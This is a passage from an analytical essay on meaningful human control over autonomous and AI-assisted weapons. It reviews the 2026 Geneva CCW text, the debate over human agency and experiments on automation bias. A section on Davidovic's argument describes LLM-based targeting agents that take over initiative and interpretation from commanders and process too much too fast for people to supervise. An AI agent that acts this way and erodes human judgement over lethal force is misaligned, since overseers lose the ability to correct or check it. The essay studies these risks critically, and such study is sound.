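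This is much more specific than "appropriate levels", but none of the measures sets a maximum time or area, which leaves a great deal to the user. Other paragraphs fill in some of what is missing. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 prohibits using these weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover testing, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

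Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the text required human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it. In August, the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon could attack people on its own without seriously endangering civilians and fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

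### What changed in the last week

During the session that began on 31 August, "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36 became "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" need not apply to "control". Docherty urged delegates to attach it to both words. Greece said it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

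The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria said there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was good enough to start negotiations.

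Despite the consensus, states also disagreed about what the words require. A United Nations transcript records Turkey saying, hours before the adoption, that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law and that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, a reading under which a state could adopt the whole list without changing anything.

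The definition of the weapons in paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts used the phrase "integrated combination", which Article 36 (2025) disliked because it might suggest that all the parts had to be in one physical unit. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording may be too loose. In a network of sensors and software, the parts that contribute to an attack can change from one attack to the next. Taken literally, the definition could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might supply data to one, and the sensor might then need a legal review.

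### The November 2026 review conference

The report then went to the convention's 128 member states, whose review conference ended on 21 November. They decided that the expert group should spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

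Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, while the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. China had said in September only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to all.

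The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported widespread support for a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 are "supporting or open to negotiating" one. If most of the 98 belong to the convention, they make up a clear majority of its members, but the convention does not decide by majority.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both descriptions are defensible. The group's task has moved from formulating elements to drafting the instrument itself. But Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the open questions, and the states that opposed a treaty can still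 refuse one in 2028.

### Are people always in control?

Some writers think that this search for a standard starts from a mistake, because people control autonomous weapons anyway. Deveraux's claim that a human is always in the loop rests on this idea. Laid out in steps, with one step that the monograph leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once active, an autonomous weapon operates within parameters and restrictions that people have set.
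2. People also design the weapon, give it its mission, and decide when and where to use it.
3. Whoever makes those choices controls the weapon (the implicit step).
4. People are therefore always in control of autonomous weapons.

Step 1 is true of a weapon that homes in on a particular radar signal, but less clearly true of one that recognises vehicles with a trained model. Although the users specify "tank", the training data determine what the model classifies as a tank, and nobody may know how it will classify a tractor in snow until it encounters one.

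Step 2 is true of people collectively, but it does not follow that any one of them knows enough to control the result. Different people design, task and launch the system, often years apart. The designer may know nothing about the battlefield, and the officer may know little about the model. The tracing condition addresses this problem.

The main problem is step 3, because being responsible for a weapon does not mean controlling what it does. We hold an arsonist responsible for the whole fire, even though the arsonist chooses only what to light, when and where, and does not control how far the fire spreads.

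Deveraux's practical proposals are better than the argument and do not depend on its conclusion. They have four pillars: authority, restrictions, accountability, and certification of the people who plan for and use these weapons. On authority, Deveraux would count a lawful planning process by a trained staff as the human judgment needed for a launch, as it is for other destructive munitions, and warns against reserving that decision for unnecessarily senior commanders. Restrictions would come mainly from a checklist for each mission, with few blanket bans. For accountability, units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like the one the US military keeps for aviation accidents.

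The pillars are meant to separate careful uses of military AI from careless ones, which the claim that humans are always in control cannot do. If people always had meaningful control, the pillars would be largely unnecessary.

A related argument starts from the idea that a tool extends its user's will. A spear carries out the thrower's intention at a distance, and a guided missile does so at a greater distance. An autonomous weapon has no purposes of its own, so every selection it makes serves its user's purpose. An action that carries out a person's will is under that person's control, so such a weapon is inherently under human control.

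This works only while the weapon does what its user wants. A weapon that misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier has no rival purpose, but it isn't carrying out anyone's will either. A defender could say that the weapon extends the user's will only when it gets the target right. Control then depends on how reliably it does so, which has to be tested and can't be inferred from the nature of tools. The user's intention may also change after launch. An officer who launches a weapon at noon may learn at one o'clock that the enemy has surrendered. The weapon still carries out what the officer intended at noon, and the officer may have no way to change its instructions.

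### Three cases

The standards are easier to compare on particular cases: a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a weapon that searches an area for military vehicles for several hours, and the officer with one minute to approve a strike on a house.

| Standard | Ship's missile defence | Weapon searching for hours | One minute for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Passes if the crew understands the gun and the area is clear | Passes only with tight limits on area and time | Fails |
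| Tracking and tracing | Passes in most settings | Tracking gets worse as the situation changes | Tracking fails; tracing depends on who understands the software |
| US directive | Passes, without the usual senior review | Can pass after senior review | Can pass |
| Geneva text, 2026 | Covered if the gun can kill people; can pass | Covered; passes with limits and a means of stopping it | Probably not covered |
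| The four pillars | Counts as human-machine teaming | Passes if a trained staff plans the mission | Not addressed |

The ship's gun is the easiest case, although it leaves the crew the least time. An object flying at a ship at missile speed is very likely a missile, so the facts the gun responds to are close to the crew's reasons for shooting. The crew exercises most of its control by choosing when to switch the gun on, since it may have only seconds to override the gun during an attack. In a strait with civilian air traffic, the same gun would need much closer supervision. Bode links problems in how people work with air defence systems to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003.

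The chair's explanation before the adoption suggests that the Geneva text will often cover the gun, although this is not obvious because destroying a missile kills nobody. He said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A gun that can also hit a crewed aircraft would then fall under the definition.

The standards lead to different conclusions about the searching weapon. Under the chair's explanation, the Geneva text clearly covers it. If personnel name a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, but if they name only a class, such as armoured vehicles, the system determines which ones to attack. Deveraux would accept the mission if a certified staff had planned it properly. The tracking condition requires more. Even if the plan was excellent at launch, three hours later the crew of a vehicle may have climbed out to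 surrender, or refugees may have gathered around it. Either the weapon has to respond to such changes or a person has to be able to stop it. If neither is possible, shortening the mission is the only way left to keep the officer's judgement relevant to what the weapon hits.

The house is the hardest case for the formulas that governments use. The officer's approval is a human intervention, so on a plain reading the system is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text. The July 2024 draft would have dealt with this, because it extended the description to weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed that sentence as a guard against loopholes. Sari's literal reading of the 2026 definition might bring the targeting software back in if the same software can also feed an autonomous weapon, but a state that wanted to avoid the rules would be unlikely to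 offer that reading.

The US directive covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Under it, the minute the officer takes to decide could still count as appropriate, particularly with a patrol in danger outside. Roff and Moyes would not accept it, because the officer approves what the computer proposes without understanding the situation. They might excuse a quick decision because of the danger to the patrol, but they would not consider it meaningful control.

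## What a person needs in order to exercise agency

Apart from Roff and Moyes's test, most of these standards barely address the state of the person who approves a strike. Researchers who study this write about human agency. Bode (2026), speaking at a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in June, called agency an under-recognised dimension of human control and defined it as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes".

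The AutoPractices Project, which Bode led, gives a fuller definition in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). Under this definition, people who work with an AI system exercise agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do in a given context, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that can change how the system is used.

### Agency, control and the feeling of being in charge

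Control is a relation between a person and a thing, while agency is a capacity of the person. A captain who launches a weapon with no radio link has agency before the launch but no control after it. An operator who cannot tell from the screen when to press the stop button has a means of control but little agency.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives two reasons for preferring the word "agency". The debate about control has focused on the last moments before an attack, which draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. It also tends to treat influence as running only from the person to the machine, although the machine affects what the person notices and believes.

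Moral agency, which the Global Commission requires for the use of force, also involves judging right and wrong and answering for the choice. Sparrow's child soldiers do not fully have it, although they act intentionally and affect outcomes. Like any competent adult, the officer approving the strike on the house can tell right from wrong, but may have no opportunity to do so in one minute.

Agency does not guarantee good conduct. The AutoPractices Project assumes that people who exercise agency have humane intentions and do not mean to break the law. That assumption is reasonable in a guide for conscientious armed forces, but a vengeful officer with plenty of time and excellent information also has agency, and more agency makes that officer more dangerous.

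*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that following rules is not the same as judging. Software could confirm that the planners had completed every required check on the house, but somebody would still have to decide whether the expected harm to the family was excessive. The paper also warns against accepting foreseeable, avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety". An officer who refuses the strike only to avoid guilt, and leaves the patrol to die, has also made a moral choice.

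The feeling of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is a poor guide to whether a person is exercising agency. Asking operators whether they feel in control therefore doesn't measure their agency. An officer who presses "approve" and sees the strike land seconds later may feel fully responsible for it, even though they would have approved whatever the screen showed. Another officer may feel like a minor part of the process but stop a bad strike with a phone call.

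Having a person in the loop can mislead outsiders as well. Bode warns that the person may give a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. When something goes wrong, people will still identify that person as the one who decided. Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### How people and machines share agency

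American and British military documents usually place the human in charge of the machine. A 2018 concept note from the UK Ministry of Defence assigns each task to whichever of the two does it better. On this view, handing a task to software removes a human weakness and changes nothing else.

Bode cites decades of research showing that automating a task changes the work that remains, often for the worse. Air defence is the clearest military example. Crews that once tracked and engaged aircraft themselves now supervise a machine that does so. In a policy note for the Global Commission, Bode writes that these crews have either too little to do or too much. They go long stretches with nothing useful to do, then must act within seconds.

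Bode instead proposes that people and machines share agency, in a balance that depends on how they interact. If the officer asks where the patrol is in danger and the software searches the files, most of the agency is human. If the software proposes the house, ranks it above 200 others and starts a one-minute clock, the balance shifts far towards the machine, even with the same officer and software. Several such systems may feed information to one another, so small shifts at each point can add up to a large one.

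"Agency" has two meanings here. For people, Bode ties it to intention and reasoning. For machines, the term comes from a school of sociology that counts anything that takes part in a process as an actor, even a speed bump. This looser meaning helps to describe how influence moves, but not to assign blame, because the law requires human beings who can be held responsible. If software takes over half of the influence on a decision, people still bear all of the responsibility, even though they have less of the agency that justifies it.

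### When control becomes nominal

When people lack time, information or mental capacity, their control becomes nominal. According to Bode, they then leave complex thinking to the machine and miss its mistakes.

A person also needs the authority to refuse without being penalised. Bode does not list this separately, but points towards it in the same talk by calling for ways to contest AI outputs, backed by an organisation open to feedback. This requirement follows from the idea of affecting outcomes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a general account of human control, argues that human authority is effective only if human choices shape the result.

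None of these conditions can make up for the lack of another. Suppose the officer is rested, well trained and free to refuse, and has forty minutes of raw video of the house, but only one minute to decide. The officer cannot watch the video, so the approval depends on the software's summary, as it would if there were no video.

An officer who has two hours to decide but can examine only a rectangle marking a house and a score of 92 percent has nothing to deliberate about. The officer can approve every house above some score, but the software could apply that rule by itself.

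A lack of mental capacity is harder to see. The officer may have the time and the video but be tired, because this is the fortieth house of a night shift. Or nobody may have explained that 92 percent measures how closely the house resembles earlier targets, not the probability that fighters are inside. Bode also mentions action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. With a patrol waiting outside, the officer may lean towards approval because refusing feels like neglect, whatever the evidence.

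Finally, suppose the officer has all of these things, notices a child's bicycle in the yard and concludes that a family lives there. To refuse the strike, the officer must write a justification that approval would not require. Refusing also lowers the unit's strike count. The decision then passes to a colleague who is known to approve strikes, and the strike goes ahead despite the officer's good judgment.

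An officer who can refuse "without penalty" must still be accountable for the decision. If an officer refuses carelessly and soldiers die, there should be an inquiry, as there should after a careless approval. But the organisation should not make refusal worse for the officer than approval before anyone knows which was right.

How the software frames the choice also matters. In *Map of Practices*, Nadibaidze (2025) reports that the experts consulted warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". With a bare veto, the strike goes ahead unless the officer objects within the minute, so silence or a dropped connection counts as consent. Even a yes-or-no question excludes options such as waiting, sending a drone for another look or pulling the patrol back.

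All of these conditions come in degrees, and they affect one another. One minute may be enough for an officer who has been watching the house all morning. More video can make the officer's decision worse if it arrives with thirty seconds left. An armed force therefore should not set the same minimum time for every strike, but it can still ask whether its officers have enough time to consider the information they are supposed to.

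### Choices made before the officer's shift

The officer has little say over most of these conditions. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) argues that high-quality human agency cannot depend only on the final stage of targeting. Armed forces have to build it in from before a system is developed until the review after its use. The AutoPractices Project uses a nine-stage model of this lifecycle, drawn up by a research group of the engineering standards body IEEE. One of the project's collaborators said that if people have not exercised agency earlier, "at the use stage, it might be too late".

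In the house case, a designer decided that the screen would show a rectangle and a score, with the video two clicks away. Someone else labelled the training data, which determined what the software treats as an enemy position. If the examples came from a city where fighters used walled compounds, the software may flag walled family homes elsewhere. Unless somebody recorded that limitation, the officer is unlikely to discover it, even with two hours to decide.

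Procurement can remove agency too. If the contract keeps the model's test results secret, the people who train officers will not know which errors to warn them about. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to the often neglected people who connect developers with users. It covers decisions to go to war, but targeting depends on similar work. For example, someone who connects the software to a phone database but not to the register of schools influences every later approval.

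Staffing may determine how long an officer has to judge each house. If the software proposes 600 houses in a ten-hour shift, ten officers would each have ten minutes per house, two would each have two minutes, and one would have one minute. The one-minute limit may follow from the number of officers on duty and the speed of the software, without anyone having decided that one minute was enough.

Designers can also make the human role depend on a setting. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, can wait in the air and then dive into a target. A UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, says that the operator fully performs its missions, but Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Many weapons of this kind seem to have a latent ability to attack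 without a person's assessment. If so, a commander under pressure could remove the operator from the decision without buying or building anything new.

Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) starts earlier still, with the decision whether to use a given system at all. If an organisation considers human agency only after development has begun, it has already made many of the relevant choices implicitly.

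Choices made early in the lifecycle make later agency possible but do not replace it. A design team can make sure that the officer sees the video, but it cannot know a year in advance that a child will be at the window. An armed force might misuse the lifecycle account, in which people exercise agency at nine stages, to argue that its designers and testers exercised enough and that nobody needs to judge this particular house. Deveraux's claim that people are always in control is open to the same misuse.

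### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

So far the software has proposed a house and a person has judged the proposal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) considers software that does more of the work before a person judges its proposal. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The software is an agent built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. It receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, queries databases or redirects sensors, examines the results and repeats the process until it judges that the goal has been met.

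Armed forces want these agents for data fusion, combining reports from many sources into one picture. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent could detect that three cameras had caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. Older software could pursue only goals that somebody had programmed or trained into it beforehand.

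It is unclear how widely armed forces use such agents for this work. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the American company Anduril's battle-management platform, is built around such an agent. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its innovation unit has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

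The argument can be set out as follows:

1. These agents take over initiative. They decide which sources to consult, when the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person.
2. They take over interpretation. They settle what ambiguous reports mean, and also what the commander's order means, by breaking it into smaller goals and changing their priority as events unfold.
3. These choices determine what people believe about a target and what they have reason to do about it, so authority over both moves from people to the agent.
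4. Human judgement over the use of force requires, at a minimum, that somebody's judgement is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
5. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why one target is struck and not another.
6. If agents do that work, human judgement is no longer a key part of the explanation, and a person's final approval does not restore it.

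Davidovic concludes that when armed forces use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, the agents cannot meet the requirement of human judgement and control in the Geneva drafts and the Global Commission's report. The conclusion covers only those uses, and someone who rejects the requirement can accept the whole argument and still use the agents.

Steps 1 and 2 plausibly describe how such agents work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) supports the move to step 3, observing that an agent that chooses its sources gains decision rights because it determines what information reaches the commander. Often, no one in the organisation explicitly decides to give it those rights. In the house case, an agent might search phone records, skip a neighbour's report that the fighters left yesterday, and mistake "men gathering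 at dusk" for an armed group when they were attending a funeral. The officer would see a clear picture of a house occupied by the enemy.

Memory makes such mistakes harder to recognise. An agent may treat two similar houses differently because one resembles the site of an ambush last month. An observer could not easily tell whether the agent knew something relevant or had made an error.

Davidovic distinguishes agents from older fusion software, which also filters data, on the ground that people fix in advance when the older software must consult them, whereas a language model decides this for itself, or at least interprets the rule. This is the weakest part of the case that agents "cannot" meet the requirement, because engineers can put some rules outside the model. For example, a simple program could block every proposed strike on a house unless there is a recent report from a human observer,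 whatever the agent concludes. Davidovic recommends components of this kind, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how engineers build the agents.

Step 4 sets a modest standard, and it explains why being the last to press a button is not enough to exercise agency. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that supported his alibi. The withheld video explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

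Step 5 conflicts with Bode's suggestion that leaving more to the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. The suggestion seems right for converting file formats or aligning maps, but wrong for deciding which of two contradictory reports to believe, since that can amount to nominating the target. Whether a different result would have put a different house on the target list matters more than what the task is called.

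### Human staffs filter too

A natural reply to Davidovic is that commanders have never seen the raw facts. Analysts decide which intercepts to translate, staff officers reduce a hundred pages to one, and a commander approves a strike on the basis of a briefing. If approving a strike involves no judgement when other people have selected the information, then generals stopped exercising judgement long before AI.

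Armies also delegate interpretation on purpose. Under mission command, a commander states an intent and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes extending this practice to uncrewed systems, with the commander keeping authority over the mission while machines carry out parts of it. In its worked example, an uncrewed ground vehicle helps rescue a wounded soldier. Misreading the commander's intent in that case could lead to deaths, but would not normally lead to an attack on the wrong people.

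Davidovic does not directly discuss the comparison with human staffs, but the prosecutor example suggests an answer, even though its filter is a police officer, which seems at first to help the other side. The explanation for why the prosecutor charged the wrong man includes the officer, who made a choice and can be questioned and blamed. Similarly, when an analyst leaves out the neighbour's report, human judgement remains a key part of the explanation, even though it is not the commander's. If an agent leaves the report out, the explanation may end with a model that had no intention and can bear no responsibility.

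This answer works well if the purpose of human judgement is to have somebody answerable, but less well if the purpose is to avoid mistakes. Analysts get tired, defend their first guess and tell superiors what they want to hear. An AI agent might drop fewer important reports, and its query log could be more complete than an analyst's memory, but whether it makes fewer errors has to be measured.

The reply also shows that a preselected picture does not by itself make an approval meaningless. A good commander knows which analyst is overcautious, asks what the briefing left out, and can send someone to look. An officer could similarly check an agent's picture by reading the sources it rejected or calling the patrol. If the patrol reports a child at the window and the officer refuses approval, the house is still standing plainly because of the officer's judgement. Step 6 is therefore too strong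 when the approver has an independent source and enough time to use it, though it is convincing when the officer has one minute and only the agent's picture.

Even an independent check catches false alarms better than omissions. The officer can question a house on the list but has no reason to ask about one the agent left off, even if fighters later attack the patrol from it. Human analysts also miss things, but several analysts with different habits may miss different things. A single agent that serves a whole headquarters could miss the same kind of thing everywhere.

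Davidovic anticipates two other proposals for preserving human judgement. The first relies on the judgement that developers and testers exercise before deployment, but an agent that rewrites its sub-goals and draws on new memories may act in ways that neither their intentions nor the commander's can explain. Under the second, people would supervise the agent as it works, but it processes too much too quickly for them to follow, so they would need another AI system to interpret it. They would then be judging whether the agent seemed to be working properly rather than whether a family is in the house.

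Davidovic's recommendations are less drastic than the conclusion. They treat a ban on these agents as unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting them. Davidovic instead advises governments to stop relying on human judgement where it has no effect, develop better tests and safeguards, and limit how far removed a person's judgement may be from the outcome. This advice rightly guards against false reassurance, since a useless approval step can distract from measures that would protect the people in the house. But it also lets the spread of a technology weaken the standard that the technology failed to meet, as Bode thinks has already happened in air defence. A government that takes the requirement seriously could respond by keeping human analysts in charge of fusing intelligence for strikes on places where civilians may be, and accepting that it will attack fewer targets per day.

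## Evidence on whether people control AI-assisted decisions

Evidence can help settle whether people who approve an AI system's proposals really judge them. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, cadets and serving soldiers. Journalists and official inquiries have reconstructed a few cases from war.

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion makes them reject advice that is better than their own judgement. For example, an officer might ignore a correct warning that children are inside a house.

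Someone in control of a decision would follow good advice and reject bad advice. Several of the studies measure how often people follow advice overall, but that rate is little evidence of control because it combines responses to good and bad advice.

### Members of the public and unreliable advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment in a military setting on whether people control AI-assisted decisions. It tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and the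 participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in the subject increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background through knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds.

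These figures describe reliance on advice, which was not always a mistake because half of the advice was right. In practice, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

Bad advice clearly worsened people's decisions in the drone-strike simulations that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Each volunteer saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could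 kill children. The volunteers did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67 percent in the second, with 423. They reversed the decision to fire or hold back about as often. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot disagreed at random and the volunteers' first identifications were usually right, so deferring to it usually meant switching to a wrong answer.

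The volunteers could not have known this. The image had disappeared, they got no feedback on their performance, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Deferring makes sense for someone who believes that. It is worrying that people came to believe it so easily of a machine that they knew nothing about and that had introduced itself as fallible. A more human-like robot was only slightly more persuasive. There was no human adviser for comparison, so the volunteers might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures.

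### Cadets and serving soldiers

Training might make soldiers better than the public at resisting bad advice, or the value armies place on speed might make them worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

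Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, but these percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent. Skill does not seem to explain the whole difference, which remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores. Training may explain the rest, but the study can't establish that, because the public took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their AI classes.

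The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The number of trials casts doubt on this result. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which gives about 520 trials with advice, and the analysis has 516. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet was right at once and the AI agreed, and keeping the answer in those trials is not aversion. The result on automation bias is more reliable, because participants could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a right answer.

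Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and trusting a well-tested adviser more does make sense if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. An armed force that exaggerated how well it had tested its targeting software could mislead its most conscientious officers in the same way.

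*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched film clips of about twenty seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. They controlled a remote gun with a mouse and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

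The likely explanations are that the researchers had told the trainees the labels could be wrong, and that the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the experiments, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

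Because the trainees ignored the labels, they avoided being misled by wrong ones but also missed the help of accurate ones. In one series of clips, they made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. A mistake with the camera meant shooting someone who posed no threat. Accurate labels could have prevented some of these errors, but there is no sign that they did.

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), the largest military study, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to a Carnegie essay by co-author Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap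 disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This finding is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine simply because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they scrutinise what they approve, since an officer could approve nearly everything from both software and colleagues while being slightly more hesitant about the software. Closing that gap with explanations was also not clearly an improvement. If the software is wrong, making officers as willing to approve its proposals as a colleague's will lead to more bad strikes. However, the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

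A commenter on Schneier's post who went through the paper's tables reported that vengeful feelings towards the adversary were also associated with higher approval rates. If so, an officer's state of mind may matter as much as the source of the information.

### Moral advice and the feeling of responsibility

Deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable has no right answer, unlike recognising an aircraft. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on that kind of question with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians, using a five-point scale. At one end of the scale, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, for a total of six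 million deaths. At the other end, all the civilians died and the total was four million.

After making a first choice, the 62 cadets received written advice from their assistant, either a robot or a human, to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty changed their answer. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice. After the first recommendation, 49 percent of the cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, compared with 48 percent of those advised by the human.

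The robot's advice swayed cadets as often as the human's did, but their explanations did not reflect this. Several in the robot group wrote that a computer could not be trusted on morals, and hardly anyone in either group claimed to be just following the assistant. In a survey for the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, American service members also expressed doubts about working with AI. What people say about trusting machines may not predict how they respond to a machine's advice.

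No group in the experiment answered three times without advice. This is an important gap, since some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Everyone also received the recommendations in the same order, so the second may have had more influence because its content was closer to what most cadets had first chosen. With 21 people in the human group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the advisers.

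Advice from a machine can also change how responsible people feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be hurt. They decided without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

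The researchers also measured the sense of agency indirectly. Such measures usually rely on time perception, because people tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024) had introduced a task for studying how autonomous systems affect agency and moral decisions. In the 2025 study, the indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult trials, although the cadets said they felt less responsible when an AI was involved. A person can therefore feel at some level that an act is their own and still partly blame the machine.

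An officer may find it difficult to refuse a target on the software's list, even where the rules permit it, if refusing feels like disobedience. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they disobeyed to help someone. The study did not involve AI, so applying its finding to refusals of a machine's proposal is a guess.

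### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated decision aid. The crews' established practice of using the automated settings by default made this worse.

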